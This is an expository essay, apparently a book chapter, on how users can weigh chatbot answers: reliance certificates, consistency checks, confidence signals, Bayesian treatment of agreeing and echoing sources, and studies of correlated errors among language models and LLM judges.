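Many questions put to chatbots ask for advice and have no answer that anyone can look up. For these, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate", which records how far a recommendation survives changes to the question. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The certificate applies four tests in order:

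1. Ask the same question ten more times.
2. Change things that shouldn't matter, for example by swapping the two options or asking which is worse.
3. Narrow the question, for example to engineering students.
4. Widen or shift it, for example to high-school students.

If the recommendation changes in either of the first two tests, the certificate gives it no warrant, meaning no support. If it first changes in the third test, its warrant is conditional, because the right choice may depend on which students the user has in mind. Its warrant is basic if it changes only in the fourth test and strong if it never changes.

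Tests on 100 questions found no warrant for 25 of GPT-5.6-sol's recommendations and strong warrant for 36. They found no warrant for 81 of a small Llama model's recommendations. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for these tests. When asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, two models stated 100% confidence and then changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer passed every test.

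A recommendation that changes when the options swap places depends on their order, which has no bearing on which laptop to buy. Failing the second test is therefore a reason to distrust the recommendation, but passing only shows that this reason is absent. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could pass every test on every recommendation it makes, including the bad ones. Likewise, a model that always dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1506, however the user words the question, would earn a strong certificate even though the year is wrong.

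To check the certificate, Vardi and Sedoc asked people the same 100 questions. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, and the link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. This suggests that the certificate picks out clear-cut questions, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are right, because people can agree on a mistake.

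### Consistency across neighbouring questions

A user can also ask related questions and see whether the answers fit together. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 until the other agents favoured Jacob Palis.

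The researchers suspected that a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows the facts around it. For each question they wrote about eight neighbouring ones and calculated

*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same for its *m* neighbours. They then compared the top and bottom 35% of questions by this score, all of which the model had originally answered perfectly. When other agents disagreed, accuracy on the high-scoring questions fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, and on the low-scoring ones by 23 to 29.

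A user can't use the score to check whether an answer is true, because calculating it requires the right answers. Every main answer in the comparison was also correct to begin with, so the study shows which true answers are robust. But she can apply the same idea by asking related questions. If a chatbot dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494, she can ask when Columbus returned from his first voyage and who was pope when the treaty was signed. If it puts his return in 1496, at least one of its dates must be wrong, because the treaty divided the lands that his voyage had opened up. If the answers fit together, the model is less likely to have invented the date on the spot, but it could have learned them all from one mistaken account.

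### Signals inside the model

When a model keeps repeating a mistake, probes detect it better than asking the question again does. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the same set of questions scored 75% to 86% on these errors, while semantic entropy did no better than chance. Probes trained on a different set mostly scored lower, between 69% and 79%. Farquhar and colleagues' version of a probe also got worse on unfamiliar questions, where a user most needs a warning.

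A model's activations may hold information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes 2026 experiments suggesting that a model computes its stated confidence while answering, stores it next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. It also reports that Miao and Ungar found separate directions in the activations for the confidence a model will state and for how likely it is to be right. If so, a developer might one day show users that likelihood instead of the stated confidence. For now, people who use commercial chatbots can't see activations.

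### Why a confidence signal needs a record

A model's stated confidence is generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out. The paper argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. A developer can correct the model's confidence figures by comparing them with its accuracy on questions it wasn't trained on, but the model's statement alone could not supply that correction.

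A user can make the same correction. If GPT-5.6-sol states 98% on a question like those in Sánchez's test, she should be about 83% confident, or somewhat more if she allows for the grader's mistakes. That isn't enough for the user who needs to be 98% confident before having a year cut into stone. To correct the model's stated confidence in a date it recalls from training, she would need test results on similar dates.

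One of Althoubi's results shows how much can depend on the record. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers whose words had a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off but more likely to be wrong when it was on, even though the model's parameters were the same. Someone who had only the probability couldn't have known whether it counted for or against the answer.

The same is true of the simplest signal, a chatbot's answer when asked whether it is sure. Suppose it is right about 45% of rarely documented facts, and it replies "yes" after 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its "yes" then raises the probability that the historian was born on 12 March from 45% to 46%. If it replied "yes" after only 10% of its wrong answers, the probability would rise to 89%. She sees the same "yes" in both cases, so she can't tell how much it should add to her confidence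 without a record of how often the chatbot says it after wrong answers.

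## When a second source adds evidence

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly and checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that this mental picture can't confirm the time unless the person can test the picture itself. He compares the check to someone buying several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true".

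A second copy of a newspaper can reveal a smudge that turned a 3 into an 8 in the first. But both copies carry the same story whether it is true or false, so the second is no evidence that the story is true. Likewise, when a web page or a friend agrees with a chatbot's claim, the user may have found only another copy of the same information.

### How agreement changes the odds

Suppose a user wonders whether the local historian who wrote the pamphlet on Tordesillas was a schoolteacher. About a fifth of the amateur historians she has read about were schoolteachers, so she starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She asks a chatbot, and it answers yes. She estimates from its record on similar questions that it would say yes with probability 0.9 if the historian was a schoolteacher and 0.3 if not.

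By the odds form of Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the worth of a historian's signature on a date, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio,

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*),

where *H* is the claim, *E* is the evidence and the upright bar means "given". Here it is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%.

She then finds an obituary that calls the historian a teacher, and a former neighbour tells her the same. If each has the same probability as the chatbot of saying this, both when it is true and when it is false, and they got their information independently, the three ratios multiply to 27. The odds become 27 to 4, a probability of about 87%.

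But suppose the obituary writer and the neighbour had both asked that chatbot and repeated its answer. Once it had said yes, they were certain to say yes too, whether or not it was right. Each of their reports therefore has a ratio of 1, and the three affirmations together leave her at 43%, where the chatbot's answer alone had put her.

The ratio for a second source therefore has to take the first report into account. It is

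P(*E*₂ | *H* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | not-*H* and *E*₁),

where *E*₁ is the first report and *E*₂ the second. Knowing how strong each report is by itself isn't enough. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives an example in which one piece of evidence would make a claim 90% probable and another would make it 9% probable, and points out that nobody can calculate from these figures how probable the two together make it.

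Two sources can agree often without copying. In Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, two students each get five in six yes-or-no logic problems right, so they agree on at least two thirds of the problems because both are good at logic. Their answers are conditionally independent if, once we know the right answer, one student's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. In that case, a cheat should be about 83% confident in an answer after seeing one student's paper, and about 96% confident after seeing that the other student wrote the same.

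### A check that may be an echo

Often the user can't tell whether a second source is a copy. If she finds a web page that calls the historian a teacher, its author may have researched the matter or may have pasted in a chatbot's answer. A check is contaminated if generated content has shaped its result, so that it may agree with a claim even if the claim is false.

Let *c* be the probability that the page merely echoes the claim, and assume that an echo always agrees. If the historian was a teacher, the page can agree by being an echo, with probability *c*, or by being a researched page that got it right, with probability 0.9(1 − *c*). If she was not, it can agree by being an echo or by being a researched page that got it wrong, with probability 0.3(1 − *c*). The likelihood ratio is therefore

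(*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*)).

The user was at 43% after the chatbot's answer. The page would take her to one of these figures:

| Chance that the page is an echo | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 52% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | 43% |

An even chance of an echo removes well over half of the page's value as evidence. Echoes greatly increase how often the page agrees with a false claim, but barely change how often it agrees with a true one, since it would usually have agreed anyway. It takes about three such pages to match one clean page at *c* = 0.5, and about eighteen at *c* = 0.9.

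Those totals assume that each page's chance of being an echo doesn't depend on whether the others are echoes. Suppose instead that either all the pages echo the claim or none do, with equal probability. Three pages that all agree then have a combined ratio of only 1.68. For twenty pages the ratio falls to 1.12, which is lower than the ratio for one page alone. Even if the historian was a teacher, twenty researched pages would all say so only about 12% of the time, because researchers make mistakes. Perfect agreement among twenty pages is therefore mostly a sign that they are echoes.

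The formula also assumes that an echo always agrees, but someone may garble what they copy. If echoes agreed only half the time, whether or not the claim was true, the ratio at *c* = 0.5 would be 1.75 instead of 1.46. The formula also assumes that true and false claims are equally likely to be echoed. False claims may be echoed more often, since nobody has researched and confirmed a fact that a chatbot made up. If the chance of an echo is 20% for a true claim and 80% for a false one, and echoes always agree, the ratio falls from 1.46 to 1.07.

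### Goldman's followers

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she should side with the larger group. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they share his opinions, they are exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman nevertheless argues that once the layperson has counted the guru's opinion, she should give his followers' opinions no further weight.

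If the guru, X, believes a claim, a follower, Y, is certain to believe it too, whether it is true or false. The numerator and denominator of Y's likelihood ratio, given X's belief, are therefore both 1.

Y's agreement with X also adds no evidence if Y adopts only 80% of X's opinions, or only 40%, but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. The ratio is then 0.8/0.8 or 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". In a similar example from Barnett, a student rolls a die before each problem, copies his neighbour's answer on anything but a six, and writes the opposite on a six. The student is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen the neighbour's answers can learn from his only which rolls were sixes.

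For Y to add anything, the layperson must be justified in believing that

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false).

This inequality can define independent corroboration as a further report that, even given the first report, would be less likely to agree if the claim were false than if it were true. This condition is weaker than full conditional independence. For example, the web page with an even chance of being an echo meets it, but raises the user's confidence only from 43% to 52%.

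Goldman describes two ways a second person can meet the condition. She may reach the claim without relying on the first person, as when two people witness the same event from different places or two scientists run separate experiments. Or she may start from the first person's reasons and look for objections he missed. If she would have rejected the claim on finding a good objection, her agreement adds some evidence, even though she would never have considered the claim without him.

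So agreement within a small group can be stronger evidence than agreement within a large one. Goldman doesn't think a layperson should believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists outnumber them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other, and that a layperson can know this. His reply seems right for chatbots' claims too. A user who knows that many people now publish generated text already has a reason not to assume that a page's author did the research.

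### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's rule about followers isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, explains the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe his predictions. They may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology, so their trust in him is a reason to trust him. Coady objects that Goldman holds the probabilities fixed, even though learning who follows the forecaster could reasonably change them.

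The schoolteacher example can show how much such a follower might add. Suppose the user's first source is an anonymous web page instead of a chatbot, and its author is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the historian was a teacher, either kind of author would say yes with probability 0.9. If she was not, a careful author would say yes with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.5, which average to 0.3. The page's ratio is therefore again 3, and it raises the user's probability that she was a teacher to 43%.

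Now a friend who knows nothing about the historian, but something about websites, repeats the claim. He repeats what careful authors write 80% of the time and what careless ones write 20% of the time. The page and the friend together have a likelihood ratio of

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.09 = 5.

The user's probability rises from 43% to about 56%. More friends with the same skill would raise it further, but never above 69%, because they can only tell her that the author is careful, and a careful author is nine times as likely to say yes when the claim is true as when it is false.

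Barnett summarizes and replies to a 2013 paper in which Jennifer Lackey also defends followers. Lackey says a hearer depends on a source autonomously if the hearer assesses its reliability, watches for defeaters and compares its claims with her other beliefs. Otherwise, the hearer is merely parroting the source. Lackey holds that an autonomous follower's agreement adds support even if the follower's belief rests entirely on the source. She agrees that a parrot's agreement adds none, but thinks this is because parroting is irrational, so the follower isn't the expert's equal.

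Barnett replies with the example of a student, Chad, who decides whether his neighbour Beth is good at logic before he copies her answer. If we don't know what he decided, finding Beth's answer on his paper suggests that he thought she was good at logic, which is some evidence that her answer is right. If we already know that he thought so, the copied answer adds nothing. His opinion would have been equally strong evidence if he had been ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

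The same is true of the friend who judges websites. If the user already knew that the page's author was careful, she would expect the friend to repeat the claim 80% of the time whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio for his repeating it would be 1. Coady and Lackey are therefore right that someone who takes a claim entirely from another source can add evidence for it. But the friend adds evidence only because he is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, as Goldman's inequality requires.

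Coady gives only a qualified defence of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. He finds some truth in Goldman's principle, drawing on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who see others making the same choice follow them and ignore their own evidence. After the first few people, thousands more can join a cascade without checking anything further.

### Separate sources and discriminating sources

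Sources can be completely separate and still add nothing to each other. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut, each right 90% of the time. Millions of people use the strut method, and nobody ever misapplies it. A bystander who hears one of them call a bird male should be 90% confident that it is. If she hears the same from a million others, she should still be 90% confident, because they would all have said so whenever the method gave that result. This is true even if they have never met and each discovered the method alone. If Dawn, the only person using the head method, says that the bird is female, the bystander should think either sex equally likely, however many strut users say it is male.

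A source can also add evidence even if it depends heavily on another. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers but checks them all, and he catches half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer. He is then twice as likely to agree with her when she is right (100%) as when she is wrong (50%), so his agreement raises the probability that her answer is right from 83% to 91%.

A second source adds evidence when it helps distinguish the first source's true claims from its false ones. Causal separation between the sources is a common way to achieve this, but not the only one. Barnett's own test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second. If she could have predicted it with certainty, the second opinion adds no evidence.

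A more independent source is not always the better one to consult. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about whether to take a second reading from the same instrument or from a different one. A different instrument is less likely to repeat the first one's fault. But if the user suspects that the first instrument produces random noise, a matching second reading from it helps rule that out. The better choice depends on how reliable the user thinks the first instrument is.

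### How many sources a group amounts to

When many sources agree and their errors overlap to some extent, statisticians often summarise the overlap as an effective number of sources,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the effective number is *n*. If all the sources make exactly the same mistakes, *r* is 1 and so is the effective number.

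The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample to another. Averaging *n* unrelated errors divides the variance by *n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as if they were unrelated, which equals the variance for a smaller number of unrelated sources. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives an example of ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

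The formula doesn't justify putting this number back into Bayes' rule. If ten sources each have a ratio of 3 and amount to 3.5 independent ones, the user isn't justified in multiplying her odds by 3 to the power of 3.5, or about 47. The formula describes the variance of an average error rate, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also can't give the probability that a unanimous answer is true. Two imaginary panels show this, each with three members who answer ten yes-or-no questions.

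| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all three get right | 6 | 7 |
| Questions only one gets wrong | 3 (a different member each time) | 0 |
| Questions exactly two get wrong | 0 | 3 (a different pair each time) |
| Questions all three get wrong | 1 | 0 |

In both panels, each member is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once. Both panels therefore have the same average correlation, 0.375, and are equivalent to about 1.7 independent sources. But Panel B is right every time it is unanimous, while Panel A is right six times out of seven. Panel A does better when the panels decide by majority, getting nine questions right to Panel B's seven.

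Hossain and colleagues found something similar with real models. Mistakes that most judges shared affected the reliability of a vote differently from mistakes that a smaller group shared. When a smaller group shared the mistakes, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions got worse. A user who wants to know how far to trust unanimous answers therefore needs a record of how often such answers have been right.

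### Shared origins and shared errors

The obituary, the neighbour and the web page might all have relied on the same source, an old parish newsletter that confused the historian with her sister, who did teach.

Two sources can share an error without relying on the same document. Suppose one researcher finds the historian's name in a school's account books and another finds her in a staff photograph. Neither has seen the other's evidence, but both conclude that she taught there, when she was actually the school secretary. They made the same mistake because they both assumed that someone who worked at a school was probably a teacher. Barnett's strut-watchers also share errors through a common method.

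Pilditch and colleagues draw a related distinction, using two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. Any of these could produce the same correlation between their diagnoses, so the correlation alone doesn't reveal its cause. The cause matters if the patient wants another opinion. A new test could correct both doctors if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, but if they learned at medical school to misread that kind of result, they might misread the new one too, and the patient would need a doctor with different training. Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

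A shared origin doesn't by itself make a claim doubtful. If three encyclopedias all took the date of a treaty from the signed document, they count as one source, but a very good one. One source with a likelihood ratio of 27 supports a claim as strongly as three independent sources with ratios of 3 each.

A user may discover that two sources share an origin by following links and footnotes, but that won't show her whether they tend to make the same mistakes. To find that out, she has to ask both sources questions with known answers and check how often they give the same wrong answer. Suppose two sources each get the birthdays of little-known people right 45% of the time, and both give 12 March for the historian's. If each guessed independently whenever it was wrong, two wrong dates would match about once in 364 times, and the shared answer would be over 99% likely to be right. If their wrong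 dates match one time in five, the shared answer is only 77% likely to be right.

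## Asking other models

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. A matching answer should reassure her less if the two models often make the same mistakes, and researchers have measured how often this happens for many pairs of models.

### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the HELM leaderboard, where each question has four options, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

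Models' wrong answers can match more often than random picking would produce because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who half understood a subject would also tend to choose the same wrong option. But a user checking whether an answer is right still has to allow for models agreeing on a wrong one, whatever the cause.

She also needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of questions, and a shared answer would be right 90% of the time. If both were wrong on 20% of questions, a shared answer would be right only 83% of the time.

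Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, the errors of two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this trend, since two good models will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

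A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two models.

### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models as judges, which read two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. Hossain and colleagues tested ten such judges, made by prompting five small open models in two ways each. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and they picked the reference answer only 63% of the time.

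The researchers also tested three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of replies. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

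When models judge which of two replies is better, the right answer is sometimes a matter of taste, and any two judges who are both wrong must have made the same choice. A user who asks three chatbots for the date of an event therefore shouldn't assume that their errors would be correlated to the same degree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but 9.1% of them were still wrong, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of theirs. The best single model did about as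 well as all nine together.

When the standard is human judgement, models may also agree on an interpretation that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the reasons students got stuck in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60.

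### Why separately built models share errors

Developers train their models on much the same public web pages. If many pages copy a wrong date for a treaty, models from several companies may learn it. Their training data may also have the same gaps. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied package names that models made up when writing code in the language Rust. In one category (modules), 55% of the invented names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. The paper suggests gaps in the training data as a likely reason, but didn't test this by changing the data.

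Mistakes can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. To limit this effect, *Great Models Think Alike* compared each model only with models from other developers, and mistakes still grew more alike as models improved. But a developer can also train on a rival's outputs, so the comparison doesn't rule out distillation.

Similar tuning after the initial training might also explain why models' errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues tested one version of this idea by tuning three small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this tuning didn't produce the strong correlation they had found among leading models. But it lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is only weak evidence about the much heavier tuning that companies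 do.

Finally, some questions may mislead every model in the same way. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences, and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well small models did, and found that allowing for it barely changed the correlation among leading models on their main dataset. But neither measure would detect a question that misleads large models if both people and small models find it easy.

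Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or family share more errors, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. But in Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found more shared error within families on one dataset and less on another.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate hard-to-know quantities. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the models' errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, and whether models came from the same family made no clear difference. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of the shared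 error. The remaining explanations include similar training text and the wording of the questions, and the data can't separate them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Such high correlations don't always indicate a flaw in the models. If an event surprises everyone, all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, even if they have read none of the same sources.

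### False agreement

A user may show a second model the first one's claim and ask whether it is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. A false agreement occurs when both accept a false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

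*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5%. If *r* is 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%. It can't exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of false claims in total.

The share of false claims among those both models accept also depends on how many of the claims they are given are false. Suppose both models accept 90% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones. If half the claims they are given are false, about 3% of those they both accept will be false. If nine in ten are false, the share rises to 20%. The second case applies when someone asks two models to check birthdays that a third model has made up.

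The formula also applies to Hossain and colleagues' leading judges. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When there are only two options, a verdict they agree on is then right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. One judge alone is right 92% of the time, so a second judge's agreement adds about three percentage points, which is not enough for the user who needs 98% before having a year cut into stone.

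Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. The models said yes too readily, and pairs of them jointly accepted 30% of false claims. Setting a higher bar for a yes reduced this to 13%. Even then, on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false. These datasets asked whether one text followed from another, whether the answer to an everyday question was yes, and whether a film review was favourable. On simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the share was below 3%. The models answered in one word without reasoning first, so chatbots that reason may do better.

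In tests using probes of the models' activations, pairing models from different families helped very little. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing across families helped so little because about half of the false agreement came from the formula's *p*₁*p*₂ term, which would remain even if the errors were unrelated. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they share a family.

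A user can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. A user could ask two chatbots whether a treaty dates from before 1500, and then, in a new conversation, whether it dates from 1500 or later. If both chatbots answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test can't detect a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of models that know the answer.

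### Liu's panel and the shared-error floor

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, got much better results from agreement by having models solve problems separately. The model Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems (36.7%). Then Qwen and three models from other companies each answered every problem once, without seeing any other work. Picking whichever of the twelve solutions had the most support from these four gave the right answer on 17 problems (56.7%). On the other 13, none of the twelve solutions was right, so no method of choosing among them could have done better.

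Thirty problems is a small test, but Liu also tried the same method on larger sets. It raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems. On 198 graduate science questions, it raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Liu then measured the share of questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer. This share is the shared-error floor, because even a user who accepts only unanimous answers will accept these errors. The table compares it with how often unanimous answers were right.

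| Questions | Shared-error floor | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics contests (60 problems) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 14.3% | 70% |

The 3% floor understates how often unanimous answers were wrong, because it is a share of all the questions. The science figures imply that the four models were unanimous on only about 26 of 198 questions, and they were wrong on six of those. Agreement isn't always reliable in mathematics either, since the floor on the olympiad problems was 4%.

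Liu read the six unanimous science errors and found that two were correct answers the grader had rejected for their format. The other four came from shared habits. In one, every model gave a heat of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual textbook unit, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions, while the key had 3,536.

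Liu also derived a formula for the floor. Let *M* be the number of models, *a* their average accuracy, *r* the correlation between their errors and *s* the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the others. With *k* = 1/*r* − 1, the floor for four models is

*s*⁴ × (1 − *a*) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 2)/(*k* + 2) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 3)/(*k* + 3).

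Everything after *s*⁴ is the chance that all four models are wrong. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and *r* is 0.5, so that *k* is 1. The chance that all four are wrong is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 19%, compared with under 3% if their errors were independent. If *s* is 0.9, because nearly all errors come from the same misconception, all four give the same wrong answer on 12% of questions. If *s* is 0.1, this happens on about one question in 50,000.

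This version allows for only one attractive wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, where questions can have several, it predicted a floor of 41%. A version that allows for several predicted 15.5%, close to the measured 14.3%. Estimating *a*, *r* and *s* requires questions with known answers, so a user can't use the formula to judge how far to trust agreement on a subject that nobody has tested.

### Why the results differ

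Liu's models didn't make independent errors. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.47, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. This correlation measures how often models miss the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. The contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If two of four models correctly answer 204 and the others answer 17 and 588, 204 wins with half the votes. On a yes-or-no question, the two wrong models would have given the same answer and tied the vote.

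As with contest answers, agreement between models seems to be evidence that a reference is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that when two models gave the same title for the same prompt, it matched a real publication 87.4% of the time. Invented titles tend to differ because there are so many plausible ones. But a real publication may not support the claim.

Even when a question has many possible answers, different models sometimes give the same wrong one, because some made-up answers are easy to predict. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared the package names that recent models made up when writing code. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 1,005 different names between them, and both models invented 344 of these. A programmer who saw the same name from both might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the package existed.

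Open questions can also make it more likely that every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model, while without them, ten questions (12.7%) got none. Options give a model that doesn't know the answer some chance of guessing it. But Chen's count includes questions on which the models gave different wrong answers. Removing the options makes it more likely that all the models are wrong, but it can also lower *s* in Liu's formula, and a unanimous error requires the models to be both wrong and in agreement.

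The studies also differ in what the models were given. Liu's models worked out their own answers, while Gorbett and colleagues' models were shown a claim and tended to say yes. Neither study compared the two methods on the same questions with the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in their results this explains.

The evidence against letting models confer is better. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model read one another's estimates and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of the estimates shrank by 93%, but the error they shared barely changed. Someone who saw only the final estimates would have thought them far more certain than they were.

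In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with at most nine billion parameters each changed their stated confidence after seeing another model's. Dhayalkar then used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 members. With four of the eight models, the groups ended up confidently agreeing on false claims, regardless of how their members were connected. Larger models may behave differently.

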